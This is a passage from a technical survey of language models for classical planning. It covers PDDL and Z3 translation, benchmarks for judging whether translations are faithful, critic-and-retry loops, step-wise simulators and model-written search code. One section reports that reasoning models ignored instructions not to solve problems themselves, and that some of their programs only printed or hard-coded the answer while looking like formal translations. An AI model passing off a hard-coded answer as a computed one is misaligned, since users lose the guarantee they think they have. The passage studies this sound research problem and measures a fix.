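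PDDLCoder reached 89.6 percent. It works like a coding agent, in which the model chooses when to edit a file, check the syntax, run the planner or have the plan reviewed. When the model had to use the same tools in a fixed order, the score fell to 57 percent. Direct planning with a simple prompt failed on every task with more than 100 objects, but it used about 10,000 tokens per task, compared with more than 200,000 for PDDLCoder, so it may be the better choice for small problems.

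### A constraint solver in place of a planner

PDDL suits problems solved by a series of actions, but many practical problems require a single decision with many constraints. For example, a coffee company might need to decide how many beans to buy from each of three suppliers, how to divide the roasting between two roasteries, and how much to ship to each of three cafés, at the lowest total cost.

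To cover both kinds of problem, Hao, Zhang and Fan (2024), in *Planning Anything with Rigor*, had the model write code for Z3, an **SMT solver**. Like a SAT solver, it looks for values that make a formula true, but the formula can include numbers and arithmetic. Their system, LLMFP, needs no domain file and no example from the user's domain. It has five steps:

1. The model identifies the goal, the quantities to decide and the constraints.
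2. It lists every variable, with details such as where its value comes from and which constraints apply to it.
3. It writes Python code that gives the problem to Z3.
4. The system runs the code, and the model puts the result into a standard format.
5. The model reviews its work, rewrites the first step that looks wrong and continues from there.

For Blocksworld, the code creates a true-or-false variable for each fact and each action at every time step, much as Kautz and Selman did in 1992. For the coffee company, the main danger is that the model will leave out a constraint so obvious that nobody mentions it, such as that amounts cannot be negative. The solver may then reduce the cost by shipping a negative quantity of beans.

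LLMFP found optimal solutions an average of 83.7 percent of the time with GPT-4o and 86.8 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet across five decision problems and four multi-step problems. On the multi-step problems, GPT-4o scored 87.5 percent with LLMFP and 32 percent without it, while o1-preview scored 68.1 percent by planning directly. Removing the list of variables in step 2 lowered GPT-4o's score with LLMFP on the multi-step problems to 0.1 percent.

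LLMFP also worked well on Mystery Blocksworld, which uses misleading names, raising Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 0.5 to 98 percent. However, Obadinma and Zhu later found names that made the method fail almost every time on one simple task. Hao and colleagues add that the method needs clear and complete descriptions, and that the solver can be slow when there are very many possible plans.

### Building the problem through tool calls

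A misspelled predicate or a missing bracket can make a PDDL file useless. In another 2026 workshop paper, Saraiva and Kirste, in *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, avoided this by having the model build the task through tool calls. A separate program, based on a Python library called Unified Planning, stores the task and checks each addition. Their own example is the four-block request from earlier, which the model could handle with these calls:

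1. `get_domain` returns the available predicates and actions.
2. `create_problem` starts an empty task.
3. `declare_object` adds the red block, and further calls add the other three.
4. `declare_initial_condition` adds facts such as "blue is on red", and `declare_goal` adds goals such as "green is on red".
5. `solve` first makes the model compare the task with the request. If the model calls it again, the planner runs.

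The program rejects additions that do not fit the domain, such as a fact about a block the model has not declared, and reports the error. The model can also undo one fact without rewriting the rest.

Two open models of about 120 billion parameters, Qwen 3.5 and GPT-OSS, used tool calls to define 2,550 tasks from Blocksworld, Logistics and Rovers. Between 98 and 100 percent of the tasks matched the correct version exactly. Overall, Qwen got 0.24 percent wrong and GPT-OSS 0.59 percent. When they wrote PDDL text instead, they got 7.06 and 5.53 percent wrong, and they made more mistakes as the tasks grew. Task size made no clear difference with tool calls.

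The automatic checks are a more likely main reason for the improvement than building the task in small steps. The models had no such checks when they wrote PDDL text. GPT-OSS also often declared the whole task in one tool call, and runs that included such a call were 99.5 percent accurate. The test was fairly easy in that the requests followed fixed templates and the domains were familiar and already formalised. Saraiva and Kirste acknowledge that the method still needs testing on real users' vague or incomplete requests.

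### Why the translation grows more slowly than the search

A task file only has to describe one starting state and a goal. In Blocksworld, if the hand is empty, the starting state for n blocks has at most 2n + 1 facts: one for what each block is on, one for each clear block, and one for the hand. The number of possible arrangements grows much faster with n.

| Blocks | Most starting facts to write | Possible arrangements |
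|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 13 |
| 10 | 21 | 58,941,091 |
| 19 | 39 | More than 13 billion billion |
| 100 | 201 | More than 10¹⁵⁷ |

The same is true of other domains. If no predicate relates more than r objects, the number of possible facts about n objects grows polynomially, at most in proportion to n^r. A state is a set of facts, so the number of possible states can grow exponentially, up to 2^F for F possible facts. Jiang and colleagues conclude that a translator has a much easier job than a model that has to search through the states. They add that a longer reasoning trace allows more searching but leaves the problem just as large.

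This argument assumes that a model planning directly has to search, but Gupta and Nau's method solves Blocksworld problems without search, using at most four actions per block. A direct answer therefore need not grow faster than a translation as blocks are added. The argument is stronger for domains that have no such method, and when the plan must be optimal.

Jiang and colleagues tested language models both as direct planners and as translators for a symbolic planner, using 200 Blocksworld tasks with 5 to 100 blocks. They supplied the domain file, so the translators had to write only the task. The success rate of direct planning fell to 20 percent or less by 30 blocks, while Gemini 3 Flash as a translator stayed at 100 percent up to 100 blocks.

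As a translator, the weaker Qwen2.5-Coder scored above 70 percent on problems with up to 80 blocks, but only 30 percent at 100 blocks. Most of its faulty files contained extra starting facts, and more than half lacked some of the goals. When the researchers gave it one sentence of the description at a time and joined the resulting lines of PDDL, its score at 100 blocks rose to 100 percent, so its difficulty was the length of the text rather than any particular sentence.

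For these scores, the researchers counted a translation as a success if its file exactly matched the correct one, because the planner often ran out of time on the larger tasks. Plans that the models wrote directly had to reach the goal. The scores therefore show that models can translate large Blocksworld tasks reliably, but not that the whole system can solve them. A different planner with more time might solve them, since LAMA solved most of Corrêa and colleagues' Blocksworld tasks.

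### Short descriptions of huge problems

In most benchmarks, each fact in the English description corresponds to a line of PDDL. People often describe large problems more briefly. Suppose there are 10,000 blocks, and the even-numbered ones form a single tower in numerical order, with block 2 at the bottom and the odd-numbered blocks on the table. That takes one sentence in English, but the starting state has 15,002 facts. If a model has to write them all out, that is still a lot of output, even though the number of facts grows only polynomially.

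Jiang and colleagues wrote 270 compact descriptions of this kind for Blocksworld, Childsnack, Transport and Elevators. Direct planning failed almost completely. Ordinary translation became less accurate as the problems grew, and in some cases even the best models' accuracy fell to zero. Accuracy held up better in Childsnack. With 300 children, Gemini 3 Flash still translated 80 percent of the tasks correctly and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 90 percent, but neither could complete the tasks with 1,000 children.

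The solution was to have the model write a program that generates the PDDL. For the tower of even-numbered blocks, three lines of Python are enough to produce all 4,999 "on" facts:

```
tower = [f"b{i}" for i in range(2, 10001, 2)]
for under, top in zip(tower, tower[1:]):
    print(f"(on {top} {under})")
```

The length of such a program hardly depends on the number of blocks. With this method, the best models translated every task in the benchmark correctly, and the weaker Qwen model improved. DeepSeek's reasoning traces stayed about the same length as the problems grew. On the more complex Childsnack and Elevators tasks, ordinary translation took 1.5 to almost 4 times as many reasoning tokens.

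A program can also repeat a mistake many times. In a sample of Qwen's faulty Childsnack programs, every error was in the loop that assigns children to the tables where they wait for their sandwiches. One wrong rule there can send a whole group of children to the wrong table.

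## How often is the translated problem the right one?

A planner's guarantees cover the files it reads, which may not describe the problem the user had in mind. Suppose a language model writes the Blocksworld domain but leaves out one precondition of "pick-up", that the block must be clear. For the three-block task, a planner then returns this plan:

1. pick-up B
2. stack B C
3. pick-up A
4. stack A B

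At step 3, the hand pulls A out from under C and B. At the end, A is on B, B is on C, and C is still on A, which is impossible. The plan has four actions, but the real task needs six. VAL would still accept the plan, and A* could even prove it optimal, since lifting and stacking both A and B takes at least four actions.

A mistake in the task file can be harder to notice. If the model swaps the blocks in both goal facts and writes "B on A" and "C on B", the planner builds the tower upside down. The shortest plan for that goal also has six actions, and a real robot could carry out all of them. Only someone who compares the result with the request would see the error.

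### Parsing, solving and meaning

A translation can be tested for three separate things: whether the files parse, whether a planner can solve them, and whether they describe the problem in the text. The first two tests are easy to automate. Katz and colleagues point out that most translation systems use VAL to catch syntax errors but rarely deal with deeper errors, such as missing preconditions.

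*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) measured all three. The benchmark pairs 145,918 English descriptions with correct task files, in Blocksworld, Gripper and a simplified Floortile. The model receives the domain file and writes only the task file. Some descriptions list every fact, while others summarise, for example by asking for every tower to be turned upside down.

Of GPT-4o's task files, 96.1 percent parsed and 94.4 percent were solvable, but only 24.8 percent were correct. A planner would have solved the wrong problem about 70 percent of the time without any sign of an error. Gemma 2 27B had the best score, 34.2 percent, after further training on the benchmark's examples.

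The models misunderstood the text less often than these figures suggest. In many errors, the models added object types, such as "block", to files for domains that do not use types. They probably learned this from other versions of the same domains. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored the types, so many files marked incorrect had the facts right.

### When two task files are equivalent

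One problem can have many correct task files, so comparing the text is not enough. In the three-block task, the goal is "A on B" and "B on C". A file that adds "C on the table", "A clear" and "hand empty" to the goal describes the same problem, because with only three blocks those facts must hold whenever the first two do.

Planetarium's program compares two files as follows:

1. It turns each file's starting state and goal into graphs, with a node for every object and every fact. Links connect each fact to its objects and record their order, so "A on B" differs from "B on A".
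2. It adds to each goal any fact that must be true in every reachable state that satisfies the goal.
3. It joins each file's two graphs, so that every object appears once, with its facts from both the start and the goal.
4. It looks for a way to pair the objects of one file with those of the other that makes the joined graphs identical.

The names of the blocks make no difference, but the program must pair each block with the same counterpart at the start and at the end, which is how it would catch the upside-down tower. The right and wrong goals alone would match, since each is a tower of three blocks. But C starts on A in both files, so the program has to pair C with C and A with A, and then the goals differ.

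Some requests, such as "make a tower of height 3", leave the choice of blocks open. For these, the program skips the third step and compares the starts and the goals separately, so any three blocks will do.

Zuo and colleagues proved that their method accepts two files if and only if the files are equivalent. However, its second step relies on rules that someone has to write for each domain, so the method is available for only a few domains.

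### Newer models on task files

*Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey from August 2026, still cites *Planetarium*'s results, giving 24.8 to 34.2 percent as the accuracy of translation into PDDL on that benchmark. The best models were already scoring far higher by then.

*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on about 60 Planetarium tasks. Each model could correct its file up to twice, using comments from a language model and error messages from the parser, planner and validator. The table shows the final percentages, with GPT-4o's single-attempt results from 2024 for comparison.

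| Model | Parses | Solvable | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 96 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 65 | 27 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The corrections explain little of the improvement, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 already got 93 and 97 percent right at the first attempt. The tasks were fairly small, averaging about 18 facts, whereas about 80 percent of the tasks in the full benchmark have more than 40. But GPT-4.1-mini got only 18 percent right at its first attempt, so small tasks alone do not produce high scores.

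Other domains had no exact test, so Rosa and colleagues could only check whether a file contained the same facts as the reference file, ignoring object names. This check is stricter than necessary, because a file with different facts can still describe the same problem. In Depot, Logistics and Satellite, GPT-5.5 matched the reference 67 percent of the time, and 98 percent when the prompt included a worked example. Many of its mismatches without the example were therefore probably differences of convention. The example raised Claude Opus 4.7's score only from 61 to 67 percent.

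Matches were rarest in tasks with numbers or durations, which use PDDL 2.1. Without a worked example, GPT-5.5 matched the reference in 7 percent of these tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in 25 percent, although planners could solve nearly all the files the models wrote. Some of the unmatched files may still be right. But the errors that Rosa and colleagues found in such tasks included leaving out the quantity that the plan should minimise, so a planner may find the shortest plan instead of the one that minimises that quantity.

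A language model could not reliably judge whether a file was faithful to the text. When the researchers checked 24 of its judgments by hand, they agreed with 13, about as many as they would expect from random guessing. The model had rejected eight faithful files and accepted three unfaithful ones.

Smaller models often fail earlier, by writing files that parse but have no solution. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced NL-PDDL-Bench, which has about 460,000 solvable tasks in 13 domains, with English descriptions that a program wrote from templates. On 1,000 test tasks, 76 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's files parsed, but a planner could solve only 10 percent of those. After the model was trained on examples from the benchmark, 86 percent of its files parsed, and 80 percent of those were solvable. The same training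 helped two other models but made GPT-OSS-20B worse.

One typical fault was a missing road between two places, which left a truck unable to reach its destination. An unsolvable file at least alerts the user that something is wrong. Most of GPT-4o's faulty Planetarium files would not have done so. Solvability is also weak evidence that a file describes the right problem. After training, the facts in Llama's files overlapped with the correct ones by an average of 83 percent, and a single wrong fact can change the problem.

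### Writing a whole domain

A model that also writes the domain has to get the rules right as well as the facts. Testing this fairly requires new domains, because models can reproduce well-known ones such as Blocksworld from memory. For *ALPSBench*, Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues wrote 24 domains by hand and had nine models, including GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, fill in the actions. The models received descriptions of the domain, its types and its predicates, but for each action they sometimes got only the name and parameters.

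To compare a model's domain with the original, the researchers used a planner to generate up to 100 plans with each domain for each of two tasks. They counted the domains as equivalent if every plan from one also worked in the other. Nearly all the files from the strongest models parsed, but GPT-5-mini, which had the best result on the 16 easier domains, produced equivalent versions of just five.

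This test can miss errors that none of the plans expose, so the true number may be even lower. But no model can reliably infer the rules of an invented world from the names of its actions, so some of these failures reflect missing information rather than poor translation.

In the eight hardest domains, the most common fault was that the model's version allowed plans that broke the original rules, although plans from the original domain still worked in it. The usual cause was a missing precondition, as in the faulty "pick-up" action. Models also had trouble noticing missing facts. When asked whether an action contained a fact that did not belong, they were right 83 percent of the time on average, but only 70.5 percent when asked whether a fact was missing.

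Laule and colleagues ran each plan in a simulator that followed the intended rules, instead of comparing domains. This test accepts any description of the problem that produces a working plan. The table shows the results for four models using the team's PDDLCoder system on the same 106 problems.

| Model | No valid PDDL | No plan found | Plan fails in simulator | Plan works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
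| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 2 | 31 | 65 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26 | 3 | 21 | 56 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 45 | 1 | 49 | 11 |

The fourth column shows how many of the planner's plans solved the wrong problem. This happened with 9 of the 104 plans found using DeepSeek V4 Flash, about a third of those using Gemma, and about four-fifths of those using Qwen. A few of these failures may instead come from converting the plans into the simulator's format. A language model did the conversion, and in a separate check about 2 percent of correct plans failed afterward.

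A working plan does not prove that the domain is right, since another task may depend on a rule that this one did not. The simulator also does not check whether a plan is as short as possible. If a model adds an unnecessary precondition to the domain, a planner may return a plan that works but is longer than necessary, and prove only that no shorter one exists in that domain.

### Solving the problem before translating it

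*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reported that reasoning models often do much of the search that translate-and-solve is supposed to leave to the solver. The study examined 2,000 translations by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. The problems were of four kinds: finding a time for a meeting, planning a day of meetings in different places, logic puzzles, and Blocksworld. Some translations were in PDDL or Z3 code, for which a solver does the search, and others were in plain Python, in which the models had to program the search.

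Although the prompt instructed the models not to solve the problem in their reasoning, 85 percent of the traces contained some of the solver's work, such as testing meeting times and ruling them out, and 77 percent contained a complete answer. This work took up 24 percent of all reasoning tokens. Most of it was wasted because the programs usually computed the answer again. Traces with more of it were no more likely to lead to correct programs.

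More seriously, 9 percent of the programs took some or all of their answer from the trace. Of these 163, 47 simply printed the answer, 88 had some of the decisions hard-coded, and 28 searched in an order chosen to reach the trace's answer. A program that prints an answer gives no guarantee, even if it looks like a formal translation.

Errors in the trace usually carried over to the programs. When the trace's answer was wrong, all 19 programs that only printed an answer were wrong too, as were 12 of the 13 with decisions written into them. Programs that did their own search still got the right answer in 32 percent of these cases. When the trace's answer is right, checking the output doesn't show whether a program searched for the answer or only printed it.

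This was less of a problem with PDDL. In Blocksworld, models did some of the solver's work in only 51 percent of the traces that led to PDDL, and that work made up about 4 percent of their text on average. The prompt for these tasks included the correct task file, which may have helped. Of the 47 programs that only printed an answer, GPT-OSS-120B wrote 40, all in Python for the day of meetings.

Warning the models in the prompt reduced the behaviour by only about a quarter. Hiding the values worked better. For example, "Ann is free from 9:00 to 11:00" might become "Person1 is free from T1 to T2", and the program receives the real names and times only when it runs. This leaves the model with almost nothing to solve the problem with, and it cut the tokens spent on solving by 97 percent with no loss of accuracy.

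Amonkar and colleagues tried this with two models on the two sets of scheduling problems, in Python and Z3. It would be harder to apply to a PDDL task file, because the file consists almost entirely of specific objects and facts. A model could instead write a program that generates the file once the values are known.

### What classical PDDL cannot express

Some requests have no correct translation into classical PDDL. Katz and colleagues give an example from AppWorld, a test environment in which an agent carries out everyday tasks by calling the functions of apps. The agent has to send payments through Venmo, a payment app, to "all" of the user's friends. This causes several difficulties:

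- **Unknown facts.** Whether a payment is possible may depend on the app's response to an earlier call. A classical task has to specify every relevant fact at the start.
- **Unknown or new objects.** A PDDL goal can cover all friends only if the task file lists them, and the agent does not know how many there are until it asks the app. Nor can an action create an object. If the app generates a receipt that a later step needs, the planner has no name for it.
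- **Loops.** The list of friends may fill several pages, so the agent has to keep requesting the next page until none are left. A classical plan is a fixed sequence with no way to write "repeat until".
- **Uncertain outcomes.** A payment may go through or the app may decline it, but a classical action has only one outcome.

An agent can work around some of these limits by alternating between planning and acting. It might fetch the list of friends first, write a task file that names them, and plan again if a payment fails. But something outside the planner has to collect the pages, convert the data and decide when to replan. Katz and colleagues think current systems that translate into PDDL can't do this, which is one reason they see more promise in having models write programs that act directly.

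A translator should at least recognise when a request does not fit the domain. Balyo and colleagues tested for this in six models from 2025, giving each model a domain and a list of objects and asking it to write only the goal. Of the 90 goals, 45 had no correct translation, for example because the domain lacked a suitable predicate.

The models' scores of 92 to 96 percent therefore cover both translating and refusing. Each model wrote a goal for two to four of the 45 impossible requests, and a planner given one of those goals would have worked on something the user had not asked for. The models made this error much more often before the researchers' prompt listed reasons why a goal might be impossible to express. The scores may be slightly too high, because any refusal of an impossible request counted as correct, whatever explanation the model gave.

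## What does an outside checker or simulator add?

In translate-and-solve, the language model writes the problem and a planner finds the plan. Alternatively, the model can write the plan and outside software can test it. A checker is usually easier to build than a planner, and it can cover requirements that classical PDDL cannot express.

### Propose, test, try again

The best-known design of this kind is LLM-Modulo, which Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, set out as a loop:

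1. The model reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. The system converts the plan into the format that each **critic** needs. A critic is a program that tests one aspect of a plan.
3. Hard critics test correctness. For a PDDL task, VAL can do this. Soft critics judge things like style and the user's preferences, and can be language models themselves.
4. If a hard critic rejects the plan, a controller combines the complaints into a new prompt and the model tries again.
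5. The system releases a plan once every hard critic accepts it.

If the model's plan for the three-block task began with "pick-up A", VAL would report that A is not clear, and the next prompt would include that error. Critics can also give less detail ("try again") or more, such as a list of every error or a suggested repair. People may help write the domain and clarify the request, but they take no part in the repeated prompting. Someone who keeps prompting until the answer looks right may be supplying the solution, which is the Clever Hans problem again.

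Kambhampati's group had already tried this with GPT-4 and VAL in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). In each domain, they took 50 tasks that GPT-4 had failed and allowed up to 15 rounds of feedback.

| Domain | Solved at first attempt, all tasks (%) | Solved with feedback, out of 50 failed tasks | Average rounds when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 34 | 41 | 3.7 |
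| Logistics | 14 | 35 | 3.3 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 5 | 7.0 |

With feedback, GPT-4 solved 82 percent of 50 Blocksworld tasks that it had already failed. Kambhampati and colleagues later described this as an improvement to 82 percent, which understates the result because the 50 tasks included none that GPT-4 had solved without feedback. If those tasks were typical of its failures, GPT-4 with feedback would solve about 88 percent of all the Blocksworld tasks. Feedback helped much less when the names were misleading, because GPT-4 rarely produced a plan that passed VAL's check.

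The group also tried the loop on travel planning, with critics for requirements such as the budget and a variety of attractions. The best earlier prompting methods had succeeded only 0.7 percent of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Ten rounds of criticism raised the success rate about sixfold, to roughly 4 percent. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a planner can be orders of magnitude more efficient on problems it can solve. They consider the loop more useful for problems like travel planning, which are hard to state in a planner's language.

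An outside program can also repair a flawed plan instead of sending it back to the language model. The planner LPG can start from any sequence of actions and fix its faults one by one. On Blocksworld, it needed 8.9 search steps on average when it started from GPT-4's plans, compared with 15.8 when it started from nothing, although the final plans were about two actions longer. On Mystery Blocksworld, starting from GPT-4's plans did not reduce the number of steps.

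GPT-4's suggestions helped people less. In the same paper, 48 volunteers who saw a plan from GPT-4 were no more accurate or faster than 49 who planned unaided, and three of the 48 accepted a wrong plan.

### Why the loop is sound but not complete

LLM-Modulo, like any system that discards the plans a validator rejects, is as sound as its hard critics. Checking plans is useful even if the model gets no second attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 115 of the 360 tasks in Corrêa and colleagues' comparison, and a user could at least identify those failures with a validator.

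Critics do not make the loop complete. If the model never writes a valid plan, the loop runs until it reaches its limit, and the user doesn't learn whether a plan exists. By contrast, a planner that has searched every reachable state without finding the goal has proved that no plan exists.

More attempts should still help. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

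1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Kambhampati and colleagues report an average success rate of about 12 percent for GPT-4. With p = 0.12 and k = 15, the formula gives about 85 percent.

The 12 percent figure is an average over many tasks. In the extreme case, the model might always solve 12 percent of the tasks and never the rest, and 15 attempts would then be no better than one.

Retrying until a checker accepted an answer helped GPT-4, but less than its success rate on a single attempt would suggest. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) sent it the same prompt repeatedly until a checker accepted an answer. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved 40 percent of the tasks with one attempt. If each attempt had independently had a 40 percent chance on every task, fifteen attempts would have solved more than 99 percent. GPT-4 solved 68 percent, and ten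 more attempts added only four points. In Mystery Blocksworld, the same calculation gives a rise from 4 to 46 percent, but GPT-4 reached only 9 percent.

Kambhampati and colleagues suggest having the controller vary the prompt so that the model proposes different kinds of plan. This makes the loop more likely to find a plan but does not guarantee that it will find one whenever one exists.

### Models as their own critics

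An outside checker would be unnecessary if a model could check its own plans. Stechly and colleagues dispute the usual argument that it can, which is that checking an answer is easier than finding one. They say that checking is easier in terms of computation, which doesn't matter to a system that works by approximate retrieval.

They tested the idea with GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds: ordinary Blocksworld, Mystery Blocksworld, graph colouring (colouring points so that no two linked points match) and the Game of 24 (combining four numbers by arithmetic to make 24). GPT-4 proposed an answer and, in a separate request, checked and criticised it, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced GPT-4 as critic with a reliable program. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

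| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 as critic | Program says only "wrong" | Program names first error | Same prompt up to 15 times, program checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |

Self-criticism made three of the four results worse, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct answers and then replaced them with wrong ones. In a separate test of its checking, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 valid Mystery plans. It judged 80 percent of the Mystery plans correctly, but most of them were invalid, so rejecting every plan would have scored 79 percent.

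Blocksworld was an exception, where self-criticism helped and GPT-4 rejected only 24 of 155 valid plans. But GPT-4 also accepted 64 of 345 invalid plans, so its approval did not guarantee that a plan was valid.

In Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld tests, the language model solved 87 percent of the tasks when the feedback named the first error, compared with 60 percent when it was told only that its plan was wrong and 68 percent when it was simply asked again. These figures don't fit their conclusion that the content of the feedback hardly matters and that most of the gain comes from making many guesses and having a sound checker.

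These results are for GPT-4, but reasoning models can check their work before they answer. Bohnet and colleagues published a summary of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning in which the model double-checks the block names and the plan against the starting state. The summary doesn't show whether the check caught any errors. In 2024, the early reasoning model o1-preview was still weak at judging whole plans on ACPBench.

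A critic may have to be very accurate to be worth using. In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues put the threshold at about 90 percent accuracy for both repeated correction and tree search. Their tasks were database queries and mathematics, so the figure is only a rough guide for planning. For comparison, GPT-4 was 72 percent accurate at judging Blocksworld plans.

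### One action at a time

A simulator can respond after every action, so the model doesn't have to keep track of the state. Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) built one called PyPDDLEngine in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*. The model can retrieve the current state, the possible actions or the history so far. It then chooses an action and receives the result, and it can restart at any point. This avoids a weakness of the 8-puzzle test with a list of legal moves, in which the models could not carry notes from one move to the next.

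Göbel and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly cheap model, 102 Blocksworld tasks from past competitions, with three minutes for each. For comparison, they also had the same model write whole plans. A validator checked each plan, and after a failure the model started over without feedback, so this "direct" method also relied on an outside checker. They also ran two versions of LAMA, one that stops at its first plan and one that uses the remaining time to look for shorter plans.

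| Method | Solved | Out of time | Gave up | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time | 68 | 28 | 6 | 254,796 |
| Whole plans with retries | 65 | 37 | 0 | 44,705 |
| LAMA, first plan | 87 | 15 | 0 | None |
| LAMA, improving its plan | 87 | 15 | 0 | None |

The simulator method solved three more tasks than the direct method, at 5.7 times the cost per solution. Göbel and colleagues call the advantage consistent but modest. However, each task was run only once, so a difference of three could easily be due to chance. The direct method also did better on the tasks numbered in the eighties, solving about half of them while the simulator method solved only a fifth.

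The model had classified the six tasks it gave up on as impossible. The direct method solved four of them. The other two were almost certainly solvable too, since Gupta and Nau's simple recipe can reach any possible arrangement of blocks.

Göbel and colleagues blame the kind of feedback the simulator gives, which confirms that an action was possible but not that it brought the goal any closer. A failed test helps a programming agent more because it points to a specific fault. They propose adding an estimate of the distance to the goal after each step, which a planner's heuristic provides.

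The time limit may also have played a part. The longest successful plan they single out had 186 actions and took around two minutes. At that pace, the three-minute limit allows roughly 250 to 310 actions, with no time for a restart, but LAMA's improved plans for the hardest tasks it solved averaged 375 actions.

With the direct method, Haiku typically made two attempts on tasks it solved and 15 on tasks it failed. Like GPT-4 in the repeated-prompt test, it tended to solve a task quickly or not at all.

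Haiku's two methods together solved five of the 15 tasks that LAMA did not solve. On the 49 tasks that every method solved, Haiku's plans were also mostly shorter than LAMA's improved plans. Göbel and colleagues suspect that Haiku was recalling Blocksworld solutions from its training data, but they did not test this by renaming the blocks and actions. Haiku's plans would also be short if it was following an efficient procedure, as Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do in Bohnet and colleagues' tests.

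A more informal trial favoured whole plans. The developers of *astra-langchain4j* (2026), a tool for programming agents, asked a model to build a tower from blocks on a table one action at a time. The model sometimes chose the right block to pick up but had trouble with the second move, so they had it write the whole sequence instead.

Simulators can also run finished plans. *SIMMER* (2026) does this for kitchen tasks, checking for both immediate failures and latent ones that conventional scores miss.

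### Calling the model at every state

Another approach keeps the structure of a search algorithm but uses the language model for the individual decisions. In *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), GPT-4 proposes several possible next steps and rates how promising each is. An ordinary search algorithm then decides which to pursue and can go back when a path fails, which gives the model something like a planner's open list (the states it has yet to explore).

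The drawback is the number of model calls. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that on the Game of 24, the search visited about 70 states and made four calls for each. It estimates that this took more than 100 times the computation of a single worked answer. *Tree of Thoughts* also acknowledges that the method uses more resources than sampling several answers.

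Planning tasks can require far more states. In Helmert and Domshlak's nine-block example, A* with LM-Cut expanded 13,162 states in 14 seconds. At four calls per state and one second per call, the same search would take more than 14 hours.

Katz and colleagues object that researchers have coped with this by restricting the search, for example by limiting its depth or the number of states it keeps. A restricted search can miss a plan that exists. Suppose a search of the three-block task keeps only the most promising new state at each step, using the relaxed estimates from the earlier A* example:

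1. From the start, the hand can lift B or C. Holding B has the lower estimate, so the search keeps that state and discards the other.
2. The only new state it can reach from there has B on C, with C still on A.
3. The only possible action is now to lift B again, which leads back to a state the search has already visited. It stops without a plan.

A* considered the same states but could return to the one with C in the hand. The search can also lose soundness if the model itself decides which actions are possible and whether the goal holds, because one wrong answer can put an illegal step into the final plan.

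Kambhampati and colleagues doubt that *Tree of Thoughts* is a search method. They see the tree as a way to generate varied prompts, and think any guarantee comes from an outside checker. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) instead describes such systems in classical search terms, which makes it easier to see which component the model replaces.

*Thought of Search* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024) reports that on four search problems, methods from the literature needed hundreds of thousands of model calls and were much less accurate than having a model write the search code once. *TESS* (2026), a system for household-style tasks, takes a similar approach to simulation. For each type of action, the model writes one Python function that tests whether the action is possible and another that updates the state. The search can then predict the result of an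 action without another model call, but a missing precondition in one of these functions would cause the same problems as one in a PDDL file.

*Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) tested planning programs written by models and concludes that soundness is important for performance but completeness is not always necessary. The model calls are harder to avoid. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) reduces their number by ranking steps according to the probabilities the model assigned when it wrote them, instead of asking the model to rate each one. In the Game of 24 example, this could remove three of the four calls per state, but the model would still have to generate every step that the search considers.

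## Can a language model write the planner instead?

Calling a language model at every state makes search slow and expensive. Instead, a model can write code once for a whole domain, and ordinary software can then use that code to solve every task in the domain without calling the model again. The code might define the domain's rules, estimate the distance to the goal for a planner's search, or produce plans without search.

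### Code for the rules

Breadth-first search needs only two things from a problem: a **successor function**, which lists the states that one action can reach, and a test for the goal. In *Thought of Search*, the model writes both in Python. For the three-block task, the code might look like this, with each tower written from the bottom up:

```
def successors(towers):
    for tower in towers:
        block, below = tower[-1], tower[:-1]
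        rest = towers - {tower}
        if below:
            rest = rest | {below}
            yield rest | {(block,)}
        for other in towers - {tower}:
            yield (rest - {other}) | {other + (block,)}

def is_goal(towers):
    return ("C", "B", "A") in towers
```

At the start, C is on A, and B is on the table beside them. The successor function produces three states from this one: C on the table, C on B, and B on C. Breadth-first search then reaches the goal in three moves, or six actions if lifting and setting down count separately.

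The search is sound and complete if both functions are correct. But if the model wrote `tower[0], tower[1:]` instead of `tower[-1], tower[:-1]`, the code would pull blocks from the bottom of towers. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) point out in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* that *Thought of Search* needs a person to give feedback when the code is wrong, and that searching without a heuristic works only for small tasks.

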